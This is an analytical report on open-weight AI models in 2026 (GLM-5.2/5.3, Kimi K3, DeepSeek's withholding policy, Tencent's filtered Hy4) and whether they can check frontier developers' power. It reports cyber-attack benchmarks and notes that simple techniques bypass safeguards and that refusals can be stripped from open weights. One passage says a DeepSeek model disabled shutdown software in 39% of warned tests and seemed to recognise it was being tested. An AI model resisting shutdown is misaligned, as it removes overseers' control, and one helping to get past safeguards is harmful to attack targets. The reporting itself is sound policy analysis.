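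Acceleration alone would not lengthen a competitor's delay. Suppose one of two equally equipped companies is six months behind the other, and progress becomes five times as fast once a company reaches a certain level of automation. By the time the competitor reaches that level, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress past it. The gap in ability is now much wider, but the competitor is still six months behind.

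The delay would grow if the leader had more chips, bought up scarce supplies or sabotaged its competitor. It would shrink if the competitor hired the leader's staff, copied its methods or trained on its models' outputs. The size of a lead today is therefore a poor guide to whether it will become permanent.

The leader would also have to turn better models into power over others. Designing a weapon is faster than building thousands of them, and a state with nuclear weapons can threaten retaliation against an opponent that is far ahead in software. Cyberattacks and persuasion depend less on manufacturing, so an advantage there might take effect sooner. Weights published six months late might still arrive before the leader had secured that power, but in the fivefold case they would already be 30 months of ordinary progress behind the leader's latest models.

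## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: open releases close behind the frontier

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese developers published the weights of models that were only a few months behind the best closed models on sale. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights soon afterwards. The argument that open weights cannot check power assumes that nobody else will publish comparable weights in time. These releases make that assumption hard to believe for most commercial purposes. For cyberattacks and automated research, whether it holds depends on how much the leading developer can do with a few months' lead.

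### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed public evaluation of the model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found that the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model higher, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

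| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

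GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test but trailed it by 36 on the private one. This suggests that public scores make the model look closer to the frontier than it is. It doesn't prove that Z.ai trained towards the public test, because the two tests measure different skills.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

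In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. An attacker could therefore get substantial help by not mentioning the attack, and anyone running the weights privately can remove the refusals altogether.

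### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was closer to the frontier in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. The first closed model on sale to reach K3's score did so 95 days before K3's weights came out.

K3 was much further behind at hacking. The British and American governments ran two tests on it before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights and reported the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

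ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same assessment. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because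 the simulated one had no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. So K3 may be more useful to an outsider who wants to write an exploit than a stronger closed model that refuses.

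### GLM-5.3 and the ability Anthropic had withheld

The gap in exploit-writing soon narrowed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made these gains solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

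Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept off general sale since April. In 410 runs on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

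Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the dangers of its models. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar result. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, and Mythos Preview scored 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, then less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model nearly as good at writing exploits. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months, and one company published such a model within three months.

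This is the best evidence so far against the fourth premise, because Z.ai closely matched an ability that another developer had withheld as too dangerous. But Z.ai matched Mythos Preview as it stood in April, and by October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on Epoch's index.

### What the developers had promised

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, define which severe risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Two years later, The Next Web reports, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It also did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the model. Its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that it treats dangerous abilities as a reason to wait, but that is a short delay for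 a release that nobody can reverse.

Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies made a separate pledge through an industry alliance in December 2024, but it mostly covered testing, security and transparency. It set no release threshold, so a company could sign it and still publish a model like K3. Chinese developers have a more demanding local example in the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory assesses frontier risks under its own framework.

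Several other companies now publish large models. Moonshot and Mistral released new weights in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Reflection, an American start-up, launched an open model with more than 40 partners.

| Developer | Open-weight models in 2026 | Signed at Seoul in May 2024 |
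|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Yes |
| Amazon | Ergo | Yes |
| Reflection | A model for business use | No |
| Xiaomi | MiMo series | No |

The number of developers matters because the fourth premise fails if even one of them publishes in time. Suppose each of six developers has a 20% chance of publishing a comparable model before a leader secures its position, and their decisions are independent. The chance that none does is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The true chance is probably higher because the decisions are linked. Beijing could stop several of these companies at once, and they may all rely on the same closed models for training data.

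The best open models come mainly from China. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the lag would roughly double.

### How long the lag is

Estimates range from about two months to seven.

| Source | Ability | Lag | How it counts |
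|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Average over each day from January to May 2026 |
| Raschka | General | 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro | On the day the weights came out |
| CAISI | General | 6 months for GLM-5.2 | Between release dates |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | Between release dates |
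| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Back from October 2026 |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

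The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights appeared on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had replaced it, so it was 93 days behind. If leading open models arrive every *R* days, each *L₀* days behind at release, the average lag is *L₀ + R/2*. With *L₀* at 64 days and *R* at 100, the average is 114 days, so measuring only at launch makes open models look closer than they usually are.

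How far an open model trails the frontier also depends on which abilities are tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 seventy short cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart an unfamiliar program, and it matched the best models from four months earlier. In The Last Ones, a simulated network that requires a long series of steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

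Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag the frontier in general capability rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capability, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, fell over a similar period. The trends may differ because open developers concentrated on skills related to coding, but both changes are small and AISI tested only a few models.

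Public tests probably make all these lags look too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance. But Epoch's trial of six models on 11 tasks of the kind its staff do points to a larger gap. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

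These estimates also leave out the time a model is used internally before launch. Three months of internal use would lengthen a four-month lag to seven months. If the owner never launches the model, outsiders have no starting date from which to measure the lag.

### When a late follower still limits the leader

An open model released four months after the best closed model can still hold down prices. Suppose the closed model saves a law firm $100 on a task, and the open one, which is free to download, saves it $85. The closed model's owner can charge at most $15 more than it costs to run the open one. If no open model could do the task, the owner could charge almost the full $100.

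Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, and that this has raised fears for closed developers' profit margins. Fireworks, which hosts AI models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

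An older model can also be enough for defence if the closed one refuses to help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a commercial frontier model refused to help with the defence and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The case supports one of the main claims for open weights, because a defender used a freely available model against an attack by stronger ones.

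How far the example generalises is less clear. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told TechCrunch that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has staff who know how to run a large model during an emergency, but most hospitals would need somebody else to do it.

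An open model that trails the frontier does little against an act that can be finished before the model is released and has lasting effects. Someone with exclusive use of Mythos Preview in April could have broken into competitors' systems, copied their research and left hidden ways back in. GLM-5.3 might have helped the victims find the intruder in September, but it could not have undone the theft.

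Some abilities also lose value before the follower gets them. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, maintainers had begun repairing the flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview, so anyone using GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws will find fewer of them open. That is good for security, but it means a follower can match the leader's earlier score without getting the opportunities the leader had.

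A short time lag can also hide a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on cyber tasks, and that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). On those figures, the best closed models can handle cyber tasks about twice as long as the best open models can.

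A short lag may also change how the leader behaves. A company that expects to lose its exclusive ability in five months has less use for a plan that takes two years, but more reason to act quickly on one that takes two months.

### Running a model of this size

Most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration uses at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips), according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Twelve Nvidia H200 chips have enough memory to hold the weights, but a usable service also needs memory for each conversation and enough chips to answer quickly. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million a year, which a bank or government ministry could afford but a local newspaper could not.

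GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would fit on six H200s at one byte each, so a university could run it much more easily than K3. According to Tom's Hardware, running a version with its refusals removed at a workable speed would still take an enormous amount of computing power. That requirement gives some protection against lone criminals, but very little against a state or a well-funded gang.

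Users can pay a hosting company per token instead of buying hardware. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can read a user's requests or close the account, as a closed developer can. But several companies can host the same open weights, so a user cut off by one can move to another and keep the same model. The owner of a closed model decides who may offer it.

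At this level, therefore, only organisations that own or can rent a lot of computing power can act as a check on a closed developer. They can limit what it charges and give its customers an alternative. Ordinary people benefit only if at least one of those organisations is willing to serve them.

### Dependence on distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help explain how followers stay so close. It lets a developer skip some of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like. If followers depend on distillation, a leading developer could extend its lead by keeping its best model entirely to itself, since outsiders would have no answers to train on.

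There is little public evidence on whether GLM-5.2 was distilled from closed models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of copying, because the web now contains a lot of text written by closed models, which any developer may collect as training data. The timing is also inconclusive, because GPT-5.5 went on sale 54 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. That would have left time for some late fine-tuning on GPT-5.5's answers, but hardly enough to train a model of that size from scratch.

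The suspicion about Kimi K3 rests partly on its uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may explain its weakness at exploits. This is plausible, because closed models often refuse to write exploits and so provide few examples to learn from. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models in general can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Distillation could cause that too, but so could a smaller training budget or too much attention to public tests.

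GLM-5.3 is a useful test of how much developers behind the frontier need a leading model's outputs. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai probably could not collect its outputs at scale. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview's results on exploits within five months. One reason may be that a computer can check whether an exploit works, which lets a developer train a model by trial and error without learning from a stronger one. Computers can also check work in programming and much of mathematics, but not in strategy or persuasion, so these developers might fall further behind in those areas without a stronger model to learn from.

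The test is imperfect because Z.ai could have learned from other models. GPT-5.5 was on sale and scored 162 on Epoch's cyber index, only three points below Mythos Preview. No follower has yet had to catch up with a model far ahead of everything on sale. If a leader withheld such a model, followers could still learn from the weaker ones it sold, but they would have to make the rest of the progress themselves.

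## DeepSeek's 2026 conditions for withholding weights

A developer that trails the leading AI companies can check their power only if it publishes its models. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, published a policy on when it might withhold model weights. DeepSeek became one of the best-known open-weight developers in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, modify and use commercially under the MIT licence. The company says it will keep publishing weights, and it has not closed any particular model. But the policy's strictest condition applies to a model that has caught up with the best closed models in a dangerous area, and models like that are the ones most needed to check the power of closed developers.

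### Four areas and three levels

The policy is a 12-page summary on DeepSeek's website, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek judges these risks by a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting it runs in, as well as its abilities. For example, it distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. DeepSeek therefore tests abilities, tendencies and safeguards, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

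Automated AI research is not one of the four areas, though DeepSeek might consider it under loss of control. If it doesn't, it could publish a model that greatly speeds up AI research, as long as the model was unremarkable in all four areas.

In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with a set of open-weight models and a set of frontier models that their owners offer only through controlled channels, such as a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Based on this comparison, DeepSeek assigns the new model to one of three levels.

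| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that confirms a safety margin, and approval by the committee |

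A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigations with the amount DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek will not release a model at any level if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. At L3, it must also establish that the risk is some distance below the red line.

Exame (2026) notes that a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still be worryingly good at one thing. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 45 in biology, where the best open model scores 50, and 66 in manipulation, where the best closed model scores 65. It is L1 in biology and L3 in manipulation. According to Inc. Russia, one dangerous area at the frontier is enough to trigger the strictest conditions, so the L3 result determines how DeepSeek must treat the weights.

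### Separate decisions for download and online access

DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model online. Approval for the website or the API does not cover the weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model indefinitely without letting anyone download it.

The filters on DeepSeek's online service stay on its servers when somebody downloads the weights, so DeepSeek tests every model it plans to open, in all four areas, without those filters.

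Testing the model with its outer filters off is a more realistic test of an open release than testing the public chatbot. But it is easier to pass than the retraining tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because a model without outer filters may still refuse dangerous requests. If DeepSeek only switches off the filters, it will measure what a casual user can get from the weights and underestimate what a skilled team can get by retraining them.

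The separation also makes the argument's third premise, that developers keep using what they withhold, more plausible for DeepSeek. As Inc. Russia notes, DeepSeek could withhold a model's weights and still launch it commercially. Doing so could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud. But a bank that must keep its data on its own machines would need an open model from Alibaba, Moonshot or another supplier. DeepSeek would lose some of that business, which gives it a commercial reason to keep publishing weights.

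### What an internally recorded margin leaves open

The L3 condition is a single sentence, which says that DeepSeek "must not" publish the weights "unless the red-line analysis confirms" an internally recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line (translated from the Chinese in 凤凰网科技). The Chinese word for "must not", 不得, is the usual one for a prohibition. Some foreign coverage made the condition sound milder. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports only a warning from DeepSeek that it might not publish such models.

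The prohibition is firm, but DeepSeek decides when the exception applies. Suppose the red line were at 100 on some scale of risk and DeepSeek's testers put the remaining risk at 90, give or take 15. One committee could follow the rule, record a margin of 10 and publish the weights. A more cautious committee, also following the rule, could record no margin and withhold them because the risk might be as high as 105.

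DeepSeek also sets its own red lines. According to a Bulgarian report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says it bases them mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. Delo.ua adds that DeepSeek acknowledges that experts have not reached a consensus. The company describes the rules as a precaution until regulation settles, and expects to revise them. A committee that wanted to publish a model could therefore choose a lenient red line, favourable tests or a small margin, and an outsider would have trouble showing that any of these choices broke the policy.

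Some of this discretion is unavoidable, because nobody has a reliable scale of catastrophic risk and a precise but invented number would be no better than an honest judgement. Writing the judgement down has some value even if DeepSeek keeps the record private, since employees who sign a document saying that a model is safe know that a regulator or court may one day ask for it. But this is a weak restraint on an irreversible decision, because the record would probably come out only after something had gone wrong.

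If DeepSeek cannot show a margin, it can postpone the release, substitute a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous abilities. Removing them could still give the public a strong general-purpose model, though it would not match the best closed models in the area that caused the concern.

### Who decides and who can check

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee makes the decision, and weights at L2 and above cannot be published without its approval. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it considers this necessary.

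A committee like this can stop an enthusiastic model team from publishing on its own, and it brings together people who know different things about the product. It is less able to resist the company as a whole, because its members work for the firm whose release they are judging, and some work in teams that would benefit from the release. 刘 also doubts whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests.

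DeepSeek does not need outside approval to publish a model. It promises a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) with every general-purpose release, and a technical report where appropriate, but the card need not include the calculation behind a margin. Outsiders can run their own tests once they have the weights, but if those tests show that DeepSeek made a mistake, it is too late to prevent it.

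Outside testing of DeepSeek's models has nevertheless improved. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it received a warning, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

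These results bear directly on DeepSeek's loss-of-control category, and Fangcun could obtain them without the company's permission because DeepSeek was offering the model to the public. Fangcun could not have tested a model that DeepSeek used only internally, and it could have examined a hosted model less fully than a downloaded one. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* observes that independent researchers can examine open-weight models more fully than closed ones, whose internal workings they can rarely study. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model's weights, it therefore makes its safety claims about that model harder to check.

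The policy is still a considerable change. In September 2025 an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek ran such tests internally, at a time when Chinese companies did not announce their results (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*). That December DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests before release, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the company had run any. Published safety results were rare among leading Chinese AI companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for 3.6% of 857 models from nine such companies, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian report.

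### Lines that move with rivals' models

DeepSeek's three levels are relative to other models, so a model's level can change while its weights stay the same, and DeepSeek can sometimes satisfy a stricter condition by waiting. In the illustration above, the model was L3 in manipulation because it scored 66 and the best closed model scored 65. If a rival launches a closed model that scores 72, DeepSeek's model falls to L2 and no longer needs a recorded margin. If someone else then publishes open weights that score 68, it falls to L1, and DeepSeek can also skip the red-line analysis.

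One advantage of relative lines is that DeepSeek can run the same tests on two models and see which does better, which is far easier than estimating how likely either is to cause a disaster. Another is that the boundary between L1 and L2 follows the logic of marginal risk.

That logic does not apply at the boundary between L2 and L3. As the case of Kimi K3 suggested, an open model somewhat weaker than the closed frontier may still be the most dangerous tool attackers can use. DeepSeek seems to recognise this, because it requires a red-line analysis at L2 and above.

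In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which relies more heavily on absolute lines. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary documentation and precautions. For a yellow one, it should add safeguards and restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend or postpone the release until it has re-evaluated the model. The red lines are unacceptable outcomes in specific areas, such as cyber offence and biological threats, and come from a companion framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

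Tse and colleagues assess a model on four factors together. Three determine how dangerous a release would be: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by retraining it. The fourth is society's resilience, including cyber defences and the screening of DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

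This line can move too, but it depends on society's defences. If software companies learn to patch flaws within hours, a model that was too dangerous last year may become safe to publish. A rival's release doesn't improve those defences, and may leave society less able to absorb further risk. Tse and colleagues also think developers should set a lower threshold for open models than for hosted ones, and review it periodically as risks accumulate.

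The framework from Tse and colleagues is mainly absolute, but parts of it are relative. It covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a risky area, calls for the most intensive testing and outside audits when an open release would exceed the closed frontier, and takes marginal risk into account. DeepSeek's policy is mainly relative but also has red lines. The two differ most clearly when one developer publishes a model that is over a red line. Under DeepSeek's rules, a second developer's slightly weaker model would then be L1 and need only the ordinary safety tests. Tse and colleagues would have the second developer check whether its own model was over the line.

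Their framework also counts the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, because they spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a small set of countries and laboratories. This benefit can affect a close decision in the yellow zone, but the red zone has no exception for it. The framework only makes recommendations, which Z.ai is not obliged to apply to its next model.

### What a year's freeze would do

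A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the two kinds of line affect the balance between open and closed developers. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the best open model is four months behind the best closed one, which is roughly what recent measurements suggest. If *D* is the doubling time and *L* is the lag, the best closed model is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the best open one. With both at four months, the factor is 2.

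If open developers publish nothing new for a year, the lag grows to 16 months and the factor to 2⁴, or 16. The table compares this freeze over the year with an absolute line that blocks any open model above 4, and with a relative line that lets open models follow four months behind. Brackets show the gap between the leader and the best open model.

| Month | Best closed model | Open models frozen | Absolute line at 4 | Relative line |
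|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 (2 times) | 1 (2 times) | 1 (2 times) |
| 4 | 4 | 1 (4 times) | 2 (2 times) | 2 (2 times) |
| 8 | 8 | 1 (8 times) | 4 (2 times) | 4 (2 times) |
| 12 | 16 | 1 (16 times) | 4 (4 times) | 8 (2 times) |

The absolute line has no effect on the balance until open models reach it. After that, the gap doubles every four months for as long as the line stays fixed. Better defences could justify moving the line to 8, which would bring the gap back to 2 at the end of the year, but the defences would have to double again every four months to keep the gap at 2.

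The relative line keeps the factor near 2 throughout, but the best open model becomes eight times as capable over the year, whether or not society is ready for it. People who worry most about concentrated power will prefer the last column, while those who worry most about engineered pandemics will prefer one of the others. The table doesn't show who is right, because it measures only capability and not how much harm or power comes with each doubling.

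The factor of 16 depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress. If capability doubled every eight months, a 16-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 4. DeepSeek could also keep training new models during the year-long freeze on publishing, then publish the latest one at the end and bring the gap back to 2. The leader would then have the larger advantage only during the freeze, which matters if it can use those months to do something permanent.

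DeepSeek's actual policy falls between the last two columns. A model that is four months behind the closed frontier but ahead of every open model is L2, so DeepSeek can publish it only if it passes the red-line analysis. If the committee usually finds the risk acceptable, open models will continue to follow the leader. If every open developer adopted the same rules and no L2 model passed, open models would freeze at the level of the best one already published.

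### When the strongest closed model is secret

A developer can compare its model only with models it knows about. DeepSeek's upper boundary depends on frontier models available through controlled channels, which might include one like Claude Mythos Preview that only selected organisations can use. DeepSeek could not test such a model itself, but it could rely on the owner's published scores. If a company uses a model only internally, DeepSeek may not even have scores.

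This can make the line stricter when outsiders most need it to be loose. In month 8 of the example, the best closed model on sale scores 8. Suppose its owner also has a secret model that scores 32, and DeepSeek trains a model that scores 8. DeepSeek's model is L3 because it matches the best model on sale, although the secret model is four times as capable. If DeepSeek finds no margin and withholds the weights, the best open model still scores 4, one-eighth of the secret model's score. If the owner had put its secret model on sale, DeepSeek's model would have been L2.

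A leading developer can make it harder for DeepSeek to publish weights, even unintentionally, by not launching its best model. By December OpenAI had shelved one version of Astra because of its reliability, and 刘 reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons. When leaders hold back launches, the visible frontier stops moving, followers catch up with it, and more of their models become L3. Followers also can no longer wait for a rival's launch to advance the frontier.

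Whether this is a flaw depends on what the line is for. If the leaders have paused because their models are dangerous, it makes sense for DeepSeek to be more careful as it approaches the same level. If they are secretly using stronger models, the same caution protects their lead. As an outsider, DeepSeek would struggle to tell these situations apart. An absolute red line avoids this problem because DeepSeek would make the same decision about its own model whatever a rival was hiding. But once open models had reached that line, the line would do nothing to stop a secret lead from growing.

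### Whether the argument or the reply gains

The policy gives the argument its first example of a leading open-weight developer with a written rule against publishing some of its most capable models. Until now, one could reply that release thresholds were a habit of companies that sell closed models and lose little by observing them. DeepSeek has built much of its reputation on publishing its weights, yet it has accepted that some models should stay on its servers. The policy's strictest condition would take effect when an open model matched the best closed models in a dangerous area.

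There is a good answer to the reply, because the rule has not yet kept any weights from the public and may not do so soon. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model in early December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new DeepSeek model that was weaker than its open rivals in all four areas would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it much as before. Even at L3, the committee could record a margin and go ahead with the release. DeepSeek's policy also does not bind Moonshot or Xiaomi, so either could still publish a comparable model.

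The policy therefore does more to stop open models from matching closed ones than to stop them from following a few months behind. It supports the argument only where a few months' lag is too long for open models to check power, and only if DeepSeek applies the policy strictly and others copy it.

The first real evidence of how the policy works will come when a DeepSeek model reaches L3 and the committee has to decide whether to release the weights. DeepSeek might sell online access to the model for a few months, then publish the weights once a rival had overtaken it and the red-line analysis had found the risk acceptable. Outsiders would then have waited only those few months for the weights. If DeepSeek instead kept the weights and continued to improve the model for its own use, it would become one more company withholding a model from outsiders.

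## Alibaba and Tencent: releasing weights with dangerous abilities reduced

DeepSeek's policy also mentions the option of removing the dangerous abilities from a model that looks too dangerous to publish, then publishing the rest. About two weeks before that policy appeared, Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind WeChat, released Hy4, which it had trained without most material on attacking computers. Alibaba filtered the training data of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in a similar way but did not release the weights. Of the two companies, only Tencent published a flagship with deliberately limited abilities. Outsiders may need the missing abilities to check a closed developer's power.

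### What the companies removed

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and published the weights on 20 November under a licence that allows commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The model has 770 billion parameters. Tencent kept training data on repairing software flaws and writing proofs of concept (short programs that demonstrate a flaw), according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Tencent removed data on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

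Two of Tencent's own security labs, Xuanwu and Keen, audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* instead describes the finding as no sign of higher risks in helping users break into software. If "higher" means higher than existing open models, that is weak reassurance, because GLM-5.3 had been available to download since August. Tencent also said it had tested Hy4 and found that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

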